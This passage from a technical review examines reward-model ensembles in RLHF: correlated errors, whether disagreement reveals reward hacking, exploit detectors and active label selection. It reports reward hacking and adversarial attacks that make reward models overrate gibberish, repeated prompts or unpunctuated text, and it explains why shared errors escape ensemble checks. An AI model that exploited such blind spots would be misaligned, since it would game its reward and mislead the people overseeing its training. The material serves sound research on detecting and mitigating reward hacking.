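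Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on added pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and for structure. The models had not favored these two features more than people did, so training on the added pairs overcorrected. Overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

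This is good evidence that preference data can change errors shared by models with different backbones. It is weaker evidence that the original data caused those errors, since new data could also correct a bias from pretraining. The published averages also don't show whether the four models were wrong about the same responses.

Training on a different dataset may not help if its annotators reward the same superficial features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are overrepresented among preferred answers across preference datasets. Splitting one dataset between ensemble members may not help either, because each part contains the bias. In their 2026 comparison of Llama and Gemma, Christian and colleagues also tried two non-overlapping datasets and found that the choice of dataset made little difference to the gap between the base models.

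Evaluators can also fail when they share no preference data. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), models from four families judged solutions to school mathematics problems, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes". None had been trained as a reward model. Averaging made the reward smoother than it was with one evaluator, but late in training accuracy still fell while the reward rose. The policy may not have fooled all four models, because it could raise the average by exploiting some of them, and one of the evaluators was the policy itself.

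The most informative experiment would fine-tune several pretrained models on each of several independently collected preference datasets, optimize a policy against each reward model, and count how many of the other reward models overrate that policy's outputs. This would show how much of the shared error comes from the pretrained model and how much comes from the data.

### Architecture, size and training objective

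*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models. Three were trained from different base models with the same Skywork pipeline. The fourth was a Llama model from another developer, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, which has a different architecture.

All five reward models gave lower rewards to answers that began with an expression of uncertainty, even when the answer was wrong and the uncertainty was therefore appropriate. All five also preferred wrong answers suggested by the user, at rates of 24% to 63%, on questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

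Length had a less consistent effect. DeBERTa favored wordy answers, while several of the newer models penalized them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the earlier bias toward length. In an ensemble of these models, the members would score long answers differently, but they would all give lower scores to answers that honestly express uncertainty.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, since DeBERTa also differs from the others in size and in its pretraining and preference data. A clean test, which none of these studies ran, would pretrain two architectures on the same text and fine-tune both on the same preference data.

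Limited model size can cause shared errors in a more basic way. If a small network cannot represent a distinction, every network of that size will miss it, whatever its random seed. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that an ensemble of equal-sized models cannot detect this part of epistemic uncertainty.

There is even less evidence about the effect of the training objective. Eisenstein and colleagues' factuality models learned from labels on single examples instead of comparisons, and the policies trained against them still converged on short summaries. But the task and the data also differed, so this result is weak evidence about the objective.

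### Do larger models disagree less?

Theory gives some reason to expect shared mistakes. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), Kirsch argues that a large model may act like an average of many smaller models inside it. If each ensemble member averages m independent predictors with variance v, the variance between members is only v/m. Kirsch shows this with random forests, which combine many decision trees. Forests with more trees agree more closely with each other, and they would also agree on any error that all the trees shared.

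Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement among ensemble members declines slowly with model size in several families of language models. In one family, disagreement shrank in proportion to N^(−0.162), where N is the number of parameters, and the error left after pooling the members' predictions shrank in proportion to N^(−0.240). A tenfold increase in size therefore cuts disagreement by about 31% and the remaining error by about 42%, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the members' error. The size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of how unpredictable text is. The result also concerns ordinary text, whereas policy optimization searches for responses on which the members are wrong together.

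*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate language models have more strongly correlated errors. The T5 reward models don't show a clear decline in diversity as they get larger. With the same pretraining and 64 TL;DR summaries to choose from, two reward models picked the same winner 59% of the time at 220 million parameters and 43% at 3 billion. With different pretraining, agreement fell slightly on TL;DR, from 30% to 26%, and rose slightly on Helpfulness, from 32% to 35%. Tiny differences in score can change the winner, and the sizes span only a factor of 14, so these results don't contradict the trend in language models, but they suggest it may not apply to reward models in the same way.

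Forcing ensemble members to differ doesn't necessarily add information. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a diversity penalty to training, the spread increased at every size, but the members' individual predictions got worse, which largely canceled the benefit.

### What separate pretraining would cost

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If a GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second and rents for $2.50 an hour, pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 2, would take 58,000 GPU-hours and cost about $150,000. Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $1.25 million, or $6.25 million for an ensemble of five. Fine-tuning that model on 60,000 comparisons would take about two GPU-hours and cost $5. These estimates leave out staff, data and failed runs, and rental prices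 vary, but the difference in cost between pretraining and fine-tuning is far larger than any of those uncertainties.

Sharing the early part of pretraining saves less than one might hope. The second column below counts the computation for five members in full pretraining runs, and the third applies Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' formula:

| Shared part of pretraining | Full runs' worth of computation | Spread kept |
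|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 100% |
| 10% | 4.6 | 69% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 37% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 18% |

Sharing the first tenth of the run saves 8% of the computation and loses almost a third of the spread. (The last row goes beyond the range that the experiments covered.)

A developer who would have to pay for five pretraining runs would often do better to spend the money on one larger reward model. In most of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' comparisons, a single larger language model had a lower loss than an ensemble trained with the same compute, although the gap generally narrowed as models grew. Researchers can avoid paying for pretraining by using existing models that differ only in their seed, such as Eisenstein and colleagues' 15 T5 checkpoints and members of the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families.

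A developer can also fine-tune reward models from several open base models, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. This varies the pretraining text and the architecture as well as the seed, and takes no more compute than an ordinary finetune ensemble. The studies described here don't test whether such an ensemble resists overoptimization better than a pretrain ensemble.

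## Does disagreement reveal unfamiliar or exploited responses?

Disagreement among ensemble members can reveal an unfamiliar or exploited response only if the members make different errors on it. Direct tests on reward models have given mixed results, partly because some concern responses unlike the training data and others concern responses whose scores are too high.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as overrated

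A response can look familiar and still get too high a score. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built 784 pairs of answers to questions about law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys prepared the good answers. A language model then rewrote each one with a single flaw, such as an unsupported authority or a missing caveat, but kept its length, structure and tone. The team added 419 general pairs from an existing benchmark. On the held-out pairs, eight reward models preferred the good answer 67.5% to 84.1% of the time. When the flaw was a missing caveat, one model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time.

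A reward model can also be accurate on less familiar material. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained an ordinary reward model on four preference datasets, mostly general conversation and safety questions. It ranked 94% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs correctly but only 49% of its "chat hard" pairs, which include polished answers with errors and answers to a slightly different question. The model did worse on the more familiar subject, though the comparison is rough because the training data probably contained some reasoning problems too.

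Ensemble members may disagree about a response that is neither unfamiliar nor overrated. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), ten reward models scored responses that annotators had preferred. The median variance of their scores was above 3.81 in every dataset, although some of that variance may come from each model's arbitrary zero point.

Penalizing disagreement therefore also assumes that the size of the error in the reward is bounded by a function of the uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. If the uncertainty is measured by disagreement among ensemble members, an error that they all share violates the assumption.

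### Shared and individual errors

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a 2026 paper by Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab, works out what disagreement can and cannot measure. After putting all scores on a common scale, they write the score from member j as

rⱼ(x, y) = q(x, y) + bⱼ(x) + eⱼ(x, y)

Here q is the true quality of the response, bⱼ is an offset that is the same for every response to the prompt, and eⱼ is an error that varies between responses. The offset can't change which response wins, but the error can. In the simplest case, the error has two independent parts:

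eⱼ = c + dⱼ

The shared part c is the same for all members, and the individual part dⱼ is different for each. With k members, the average score has the error c plus the average of the individual parts. If the members also have the same offset, the variance of the average's error, v, and the expected disagreement are

v = Var(c) + Var(d)/k

E[u²] = [(k − 1)/k] Var(d)

where u is the standard deviation of the members' scores, as before. Adding the same amount to every score moves the average but not the spread, which is why c is missing from the formula for disagreement.

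If each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the formulas become

v = σ²[1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k]

E[u²] = σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k

The two quantities always add up to σ². Afrin and Shihab also define an effective ensemble size, the number of independent members whose average would be equally accurate:

k_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

For five members with an error variance of 1, this gives:

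| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the effective size can never exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25, however many members a developer adds.

The table is consistent with penalizing disagreement, even though the ensemble that disagrees most has the most accurate average. The table compares ensembles whose members are equally accurate, whereas a penalty is used to compare responses scored by one ensemble. Suppose the correlation between members' errors is 0.8 on all responses, but their error variance is 1 on familiar responses and 9 on unfamiliar ones. Expected disagreement then rises from 0.16 to 1.44, and the error variance of the average rises from 0.84 to 7.56. Disagreement is higher for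 the group with less reliable scores, although it understates the error variance by a factor of about five in both groups.

Disagreement is therefore informative when the ensemble members' shared and individual errors grow together, but not when only the shared error grows, for instance because every member learned to score longer answers higher.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose all five members of an ensemble give a long answer a score of 3 and a short one a score of 1. The long answer may be better by 2 points, or the answers may be equally good, with every member overrating the long one by 1 and underrating the short one by 1. The scores would be the same in either case.

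Afrin and Shihab's general proof uses the same idea. Take any function h of the prompt and response that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

(q + h) + bⱼ + (eⱼ − h) = q + bⱼ + eⱼ

The scores and anything calculated from them stay the same, but the shared error has changed by h. Adding members or using a better measure of spread would therefore not help estimate the shared error. Estimating it requires either outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the errors arise. CARE, a method for combining judges' scores, makes such an assumption by using a statistical model of true quality and the confounding factors that several judges share. Its estimates depend on that model being right.

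The proof covers the members' scores, not their internal features. A developer could use those features to tell that a response is unusual, but would still need evidence or an assumption to conclude that it is overrated.

### How search exploits the error that remains

Afrin and Shihab bound how much a search can exploit the error that averaging leaves. Suppose a system returns, out of n responses, the one with the highest ensemble score. That response's average overstatement, meaning its score minus its true quality, is at most

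b̄ + √(2v log n)

where b̄ is the members' average offset on that prompt. The average loss in quality compared with the best of the n responses is at most 2√(2v log n), without the offset.

The bound requires the errors to be sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are no more likely than a normal distribution with variance v would allow. If z is the error of the average score on one response, then for any positive λ,

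E[max z] ≤ (1/λ) log Σ E[e^(λz)] ≤ (log n)/λ + λv/2

Choosing λ = √(2 log n / v) minimizes the right-hand side and gives the square root. The n errors need not be independent.

For 32 responses and the five-member ensemble above, the bound on overstatement, excluding the offset, is 2.4 at a correlation of 0.8 and 1.2 at a correlation of 0. Increasing the number of responses to 1,024 raises either bound by only 41%.

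This slow growth is reassuring only if the error is sub-Gaussian, and rare exploits can violate that assumption. Suppose every member overrates one response in 1,000 by 10 points and scores the rest correctly. The variance of the error is only 0.1, for which the formula gives about 1.2 points at n = 1,000. But a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one such response, so if true quality varies by only a point or two, the average overstatement is about 6 points. Afrin and Shihab warn that a variance estimate alone does not guarantee sub-Gaussian tails.

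The bound also holds for searches that use earlier scores to choose what to try next, provided the errors still average zero and stay sub-Gaussian given the search history. Policy training may break that condition, because it moves the policy toward responses that the ensemble members score too highly.

### Measuring shared errors against an imperfect reference

Since the scores alone are not enough, researchers often compare the ensemble with a stronger reward model that is not a member. If that reference has error η, subtracting its score from each member's score leaves eⱼ − η, so the reference's error looks exactly like an error the members share. If η is independent of the members' errors and has variance τ², it raises the measured variance of the average's error from v to v + τ². It doesn't affect disagreement, because η is the same for every member.

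A second reference can correct this. Write ē for the error of the ensemble's average score, and η₁ and η₂ for the errors of the two references. If all three are independent and average zero, then

E[(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂)] = E[ē²] = v

Afrin and Shihab ran a simulation in which the true value of v was 0.625. The estimate was 1.626 using one reference with an error variance of 1, and 0.623 using two references.

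Independence is hard to achieve in practice. An error that only the two references share remains in the estimate. If they share the ensemble's error c, that error cancels, and the ensemble looks more reliable than it is. Two reward models trained on similar preference data could easily have both problems. An exact check of the answer and a separately developed reward model would be a better combination.

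### What the audits found

Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles drawn from five existing reward models: three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. A Llama-based reward model served as the reference. For each of 200 test prompts, they drew up to 32 responses from a small language model. The table compares one DeBERTa member with an ensemble of four members, two of them DeBERTa models, for two such generators:

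| | SmolLM2, 1 member | SmolLM2, 4 members | Qwen, 1 member | Qwen, 4 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance of the score | 1.80 | 1.09 | 2.07 | 1.28 |
| Effective size | 1.0 | 1.56 | 1.0 | 1.49 |
| Overstatement of the selected response | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| Quality lost against the best response | 1.80 | 1.62 | 1.72 | 1.45 |

Four reward models from three families had an effective size of about one and a half independent models. Independent noise in the reference would make this estimate too low, while errors that the reference shared with the ensemble would make it too high. The quality of the selected responses improved less than the reduction in overstatement might suggest.

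The choice of reference mattered a great deal. In another test, the rank correlation between two outside reward models was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. When references disagree this much, a measured "error" on an open-ended prompt may reflect the reference more than the ensemble.

A further test used school mathematics problems with exact answers, so it needed no learned reference for quality. It covered all 31 combinations of the five reward models. With 32 responses per prompt, the five-member average selected a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than a single member did on average. No other way of combining the scores, including the minimum and a penalty on disagreement, was reliably better than the average. But only 3% of the generator's attempts were correct, and there were only 120 test prompts, so the test could have missed a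 useful difference.

Finally, they tried to turn the two-reference correction into a guaranteed limit on the error of a selected response. With 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, while the median estimate of the variance was 0.017. In all 855 cases they tried, the limit was no tighter than the range of the scores. They calculate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

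### Does disagreement detect new domains?

Two tests of whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar subjects had opposite results. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained three 8-billion-parameter reward models on human ratings. They used numerical calculations as simulated out-of-distribution data, because language models tend to do badly on them. The largest gap between the three models' scores was much greater on these calculations than on familiar data. Discarding responses with high uncertainty also raised accuracy on held-out comparisons.

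Sun and colleagues tested an ensemble of five comparison-trained reward models on ordinary chat and on five specialized datasets: two of mathematics, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. The spread of the members' scores was about the same on all of them.

The difference may lie partly in how the members learned. Unlike ratings, comparisons don't fix the zero of each member's scores. Sun and colleagues took the standard deviation of the five scores, so differences in offset could have hidden any change in real disagreement. Repeating the test with centered scores would settle this. Lou and colleagues chose data that were difficult as well as unfamiliar, so the difficulty may have caused their members to diverge.

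Sun and colleagues' own method did give higher uncertainty on the specialized datasets. It uses a single reward model that outputs a normal distribution for each response, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The uncertainty of a response is the average overlap between its distribution and those of other responses, where the overlap of two distributions is

√[2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)] · exp[−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²))]

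If both standard deviations are 1, the overlap is 1 when the means are equal and 0.14 when they are 4 points apart. A dataset in which every answer deserves a similar score would therefore look uncertain even if the model scored every answer correctly. The test shows that the measure separates these datasets, but not that the separation is due to what the model hasn't learned.

Both papers compare average uncertainty across datasets. Even when the averages differ greatly, any uncertainty threshold can still misclassify many individual responses.

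### Does disagreement detect exploited responses?

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, using different random seeds for the order of the data. The correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score, which measured quality, was −0.05 on responses from a policy before reinforcement learning and −0.70 on responses written to attack the reward models.

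The attack partly explains the higher figure. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to maximize

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

subject to R₁, the target model's score, being higher than the average for ordinary responses. They set λ between 8 and 12, so the policy had a strong incentive to find responses that R₂ scored very low. When one model likes a response and another strongly dislikes it, the response is often bad. An ordinary policy trained on R₁ has no reason to look for such cases. When the team simply trained a policy for too long, at most 3% of its responses met their strict standard for a successful attack, compared with at least 93% for the adversarial policy. Many of the overtrained policy's responses were good apart from small quirks, such as too much formatting.

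The attack also worked on large public reward models. A 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter model to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and a 340-billion-parameter model to text with no punctuation. Human judges confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks succeeded. Adding about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as rejected examples let later policies improve for two to three times as many steps.

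Most of these attacks didn't transfer from one reward model to another, which suggests that disagreement between models could reveal them. But the search could only find errors that the second model didn't share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss responses that every reward model overrates.

Liu and colleagues' pairs give some evidence about errors that were not selected for disagreement between models. On pairs involving one type of unsupported authority, a Skywork reward model preferred the good answer 34% of the time and an InternLM2 model 94% of the time. The two must have ranked at least 60% of those pairs differently, so an ensemble of both would have flagged many of them. Disagreement can expose a flaw in a familiar-looking answer if the ensemble's members have different weaknesses.

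In Eisenstein and colleagues' T5 reward-model ensembles, by contrast, all members rewarded the same exploits. A response that uses one of these exploits may be very unfamiliar and highly overrated without causing unusual disagreement among the members.

### What low disagreement means after optimization

The same level of disagreement can mean different things before and after training. Suppose 10% of high-scoring responses are overrated, half because of errors by individual ensemble members and half because of errors the members share. A disagreement threshold flags 80% of the responses with individual errors and 10% of all others. A third of the flagged responses are overrated, compared with 6.4% of the unflagged ones, so low disagreement is mildly reassuring.

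Now suppose a developer trains the policy with a penalty on disagreement until nearly all the remaining overrated responses come from errors that the reward models share. If overrated responses still make up 10% of the total, the threshold flags a tenth of them and a tenth of the good responses. Overrated responses then make up 10% of both the flagged and unflagged groups, so low disagreement doesn't make a response less likely to be overrated. The small rise in variance under Coste and colleagues' penalty therefore shows that the penalty kept disagreement down, but only the gold model could show whether quality held up.

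High disagreement is more informative than low disagreement because, if the members' scores share a common zero and scale, at least some members must be wrong about the response. The disagreement doesn't show whether the average is too high or too low.

### Distance in feature space

A detector based on distance asks how far a response's features lie from those of a reference set, and it needs only one reward model. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If the reference responses have the average feature vector m and the covariance matrix Σ, the distance of a response with features z is

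√[(z − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − m)]

The covariance matrix adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A response that differs from the average by 10 in only the first feature has a distance of 1, while one that differs by 10 in only the second has a distance of 10. The last-layer uncertainty in AdvPO has almost the same form and uses the reward model's training responses as the reference set.

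Researchers used this distance on other models first. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) found that it often fails on inputs that closely resemble the training data. The paper proposed subtracting the distance to a broader background distribution, so that features common to nearly all inputs count for less. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic used a simplified version of this relative distance to separate harmful requests from ordinary requests for help. The relative distance beat the plain one at every layer and model size tested. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested 44 image models and found that performance varied widely because differences in feature-vector length violated the assumption of a normal distribution. Scaling every vector to the same length consistently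 improved performance.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used the distance to detect exploited responses. Its reward model, InfoRM, passes features through a noisy bottleneck layer. The training objective favors features that predict preferences and penalizes other information about the response. The reference set contains responses the policy generated before reinforcement learning. If the features are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a known distribution, and the detector flags responses whose distance would be reached or exceeded less than 1% of the time under that distribution.

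Across four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets, exploited responses were clear outliers, while the optimized policy's other responses stayed close to the reference set. Miao and colleagues did not see this pattern in the features of an ordinary reward model, so the method is limited to reward models trained with the bottleneck. Their result fits the earlier finding that ordinary features can make unfamiliar inputs look familiar.

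GPT-4 labeled responses as exploited based on common patterns such as redundancy and excessive caution. The results therefore show that the distance detects recognizable exploits, but they are weaker evidence that it detects subtle ones.

Miao and colleagues also subtracted the distance from the reward. GPT-4 compared the resulting Llama 2 policies with policies trained on an ensemble with a variance penalty:

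| Method, against the ensemble with a variance penalty | Helpfulness: wins / losses | Harmlessness: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM alone | 48.7% / 15.6% | 53.6% / 13.1% |
| InfoRM with distance penalty | 50.3% / 15.9% | 56.5% / 10.8% |

InfoRM was well ahead even without the distance penalty, which added little in this comparison, so the results are stronger evidence for the reward model than for the penalty.

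A distance detector can catch an unfamiliar response that disagreement would miss because all members agree on it. But it would also flag a new and better kind of answer, and it is likely to miss overrated answers with familiar features. Liu and colleagues' flawed legal answers may well have such features.

### Checking against an outside reference

An outside check tests quality more directly. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. These are the average scores from three methods:

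| Method | Genuine responses | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's own score | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Trained auditor, using the reward model's internal features | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's scores were close because the researchers selected responses with close scores. More surprisingly, the model's features contained information about exploits that its score did not reflect. The auditor could use that information because it had learned to tell exploits from genuine responses, so it may do worse on new kinds of exploit.

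*RH-Detect* (2026) tested six language models as detectors of reward hacking. The best three had an AUROC of about 0.96. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, had an AUROC of 0.817 and flagged 35.3% of benign responses at the standard threshold. At that rate, if 1% of a policy's responses were exploits, fewer than 3% of the responses GPT-5 Nano flagged would be exploits, even if it caught every one. The AUROCs were also calculated on responses pooled from several sources, so a detector can score higher by recognizing the source instead of the exploit.

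For code, a developer can run hidden tests that the policy never saw. A program that exploits the visible tests should pass them and fail the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that some honest solutions also failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. Some exploits failed even the visible tests, so checking only the programs that pass the visible tests would miss these exploits.

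An outside check stays independent only while the policy isn't trained on it. If a developer adds the check's results to the reward, the policy can learn to exploit them too, as happened in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* with evaluators from four model families.

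## Can reward uncertainty tell us which comparisons to ask people for?

Human judgments for training reward models are slow and expensive to collect, so a developer has to choose which comparisons to pay for. A response with an uncertain reward is risky to train a policy on, but that uncertainty may also make it worth showing to a labeler. In several experiments since 2024, choosing comparisons by uncertainty removed the need for a large share of the labels, but a model provided the labels in place of people.

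### Why data collection rewards curiosity

If a reward model overrates long answers, a policy trained on its scores will learn to write long answers before anyone reads the results. But the developer can ask a labeler to compare a long answer with a short one before training the policy. If the labeler picks the short one, updating the reward model on that one label lowers the score it gives long answers.

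Asking people about responses with uncertain rewards can also reveal which ones are underrated. A cautious policy rarely writes such responses, so any that deserve a higher reward stay underrated. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite principle, optimism, which means acting on the most favorable view that the data allow. Doing so leads either to a high reward or to a new label that helps correct the view.

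How much a bad response costs depends on who reads it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, distinguish between live users and paid annotators. They measure the loss on each comparison, or regret, as

regret = r\*(x, y\*) − ½[r\*(x, y) + r\*(x, y′)]

where r\* is the true reward and y\* the best response to the prompt. A chatbot that asks its users to compare two answers has to keep the total regret low, because the users came for a good answer. With paid annotators only the final policy matters, so a developer can show them poor responses if the labels are informative. The developer can still be cautious later, by penalizing whatever uncertainty remains when training the final policy.

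### Rules for choosing a pair

In most of these methods, the policy generates candidate responses to a prompt, and an ensemble or epistemic network scores each one under many plausible reward functions. A rule then uses the scores to pick two responses for the labeler to compare. The usual practice, passive exploration, picks the two at random.

Double Thompson sampling works in three steps:

1. Draw one plausible reward function at random and take the candidate it scores highest.
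2. Draw another reward function and take the candidate that this one scores highest.
3. If the two candidates are the same, repeat step 2. After a set number of failures, take a random second candidate.

A response that no plausible reward function ranks first therefore hardly ever reaches the labeler, while one that might be the best gets tested.

Optimistic bonuses add the uncertainty term to the score instead of subtracting it. The rule ranks candidates by mean score plus β standard deviations, r̄ + βu, and takes the top two.

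A third approach, infomax, looks for the most informative label. For every pair of candidates, it calculates the preference probability under each reward function, and it picks the pair whose probabilities have the highest variance. This is the epistemic variance Var(p) from the first section.

The rules can disagree completely. In this example, there are five candidates and four equally likely reward functions:

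| Response | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Mean | Mean plus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| D | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| E | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |

Without any labels, the best choice is A, with an expected reward of 3. The last column below gives the expected improvement on that choice after one label:

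| Rule | Pair | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Two highest means | A and B | 0 |
| Optimistic bonus, β = 1 | C and B | 0.11 |
| Double Thompson sampling | A and C | 0.25 |
| Infomax | D and E | 0 |

If C deserves a 4, a labeler prefers it to A with probability 0.73. If it deserves a 1, the probability is 0.12. A vote for C therefore raises the chance that C deserves a 4 from 50% to 86%, and raises C's expected reward from 2.5 to 3.58. The labeler votes for C 43% of the time, so the expected improvement is 0.43 × 0.58, or 0.25.

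Infomax picks D and E because the reward functions disagree most about them, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. But both answers are bad, so knowing which is worse makes no difference, a weakness that Dwaracherla and colleagues point out. The weakness disappears if the uncertainties are linked. If only functions 1 and 4 were possible, a vote on D and E would also show whether C is good, and the expected improvement would be 0.43, more than from comparing A and C directly. The value of a comparison therefore depends largely on how far its label carries over to other pairs.

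Liu and colleagues combine two of the rules for use with paid annotators. They choose the first response by Thompson sampling, then pair it with the candidate whose comparison with it has the highest variance. In the example, this also selects A and C.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* instead looks for pairs with a large gap in quality. Its double reverse Thompson sampling pairs the best candidate under one random reward function with the worst under another, which in the example means A or C against D or E. The reward model learns little from a label on such a pair, but the aim is to produce good training pairs for the policy, on the hypothesis that the quality gap within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. A related rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest gap that the uncertainty bounds allow. With candidates from 30 open models and a large language model as the judge,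 the two rules beat infomax, double Thompson sampling and simple heuristics overall. The resulting datasets matched or beat earlier ones with as little as a sixth of the labeled data.

Most of these rules for choosing comparisons came from work on simpler decision problems. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives one for preference learning, with a guarantee on the number of labels that depends on how hard the particular problem is. It reports that the rule consistently improves on existing ones in reward-model accuracy and best-of-n sampling.

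### The 2024 experiments

In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues compared passive exploration, infomax, double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration, which favors responses with a high predicted reward and ignores uncertainty. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The reward model was an ensemble of ten small heads on Nano's frozen backbone, and the team updated the heads after every 32 labels. The simulated rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons. It sampled each choice using the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

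To measure progress, they let the learned reward model pick the best of 100 responses from Nano and had the simulated rater compare that pick with a single response from Nano. Double Thompson sampling learned fastest, averaged over five runs. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the quality passive exploration reached with 30,000. Boltzmann exploration was the best method without uncertainty estimates but did much worse than double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well early on and then fell far behind, perhaps because it kept selecting responses like D and E.

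One prompt shows how uncertainty helped. The simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. With Boltzmann exploration, the reward model ended up favoring the wrong response. With double Thompson sampling, the average predicted probability of the rater's preference also fell below 50% at times, but the range of plausible values still extended above 50%, so the order remained uncertain, and after 40,000 labels the model ranked the two responses correctly.

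The policy was fixed in this experiment, and every learning curve eventually leveled off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute the leveling off to the reward model's limited capacity. Liu and colleagues tested a similar setup and blamed the fixed policy, since a better reward model can only choose among the responses the policy writes.

Liu and colleagues therefore updated the policy along with the reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using up to 50,000 labels. For each post, they used an ensemble of 20 small heads to select two of 20 candidate summaries for comparison. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the rater, and the summary it scored higher was always labeled as preferred. Their method reached the same win rates as passive online training with between a half and a fifth as many labels.

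Part of that saving comes from labels the ensemble supplied, not from choosing better questions. After the first 1,000 samples, about 30% of the policy's training pairs got their labels from a random member of the ensemble, without using any queries. In tests with the smallest model, choosing pairs by uncertainty improved on passive exploration, and adding the ensemble's labels improved the results further.

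The best rule depended on the goal. Double Thompson sampling showed people the best responses during data collection, which matters for a live service, and infomax showed them the worst. The combined rule produced the best final policy, followed by infomax, while double Thompson sampling learned more slowly than either. Liu and colleagues suggest that double Thompson sampling picks two good responses of similar quality, which gives a weak training signal. Dwaracherla and colleagues had found that double Thompson sampling beat infomax, but they used the labels to train only a reward model. The results may differ because a pair that is useful for training a reward model isn't always useful for training a policy.

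### Optimism without an ensemble

Xie and colleagues get optimism from the policy itself, without estimating uncertainty. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons by treating s(y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as the score of a response. Their method, XPO, adds one term to the loss:

loss = −Σ log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)) + α Σ log π(ỹ|x)

Each ỹ is a response sampled from the reference policy, and α sets the strength of the optimism. Minimizing the new term makes these responses less likely, which shifts probability to responses that the reference policy rarely generates.

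The link to optimism comes from rearranging the first section's formula for the best policy, π\*:

β log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = r(x, y) − V(x)

Here V(x) is the highest average reward, after the KL penalty, that any policy can get on the prompt x. A policy that gives the reference responses a low probability therefore behaves as if V(x) were high, that is, as if much better responses existed. The first term of the loss limits this optimism wherever comparisons contradict it.

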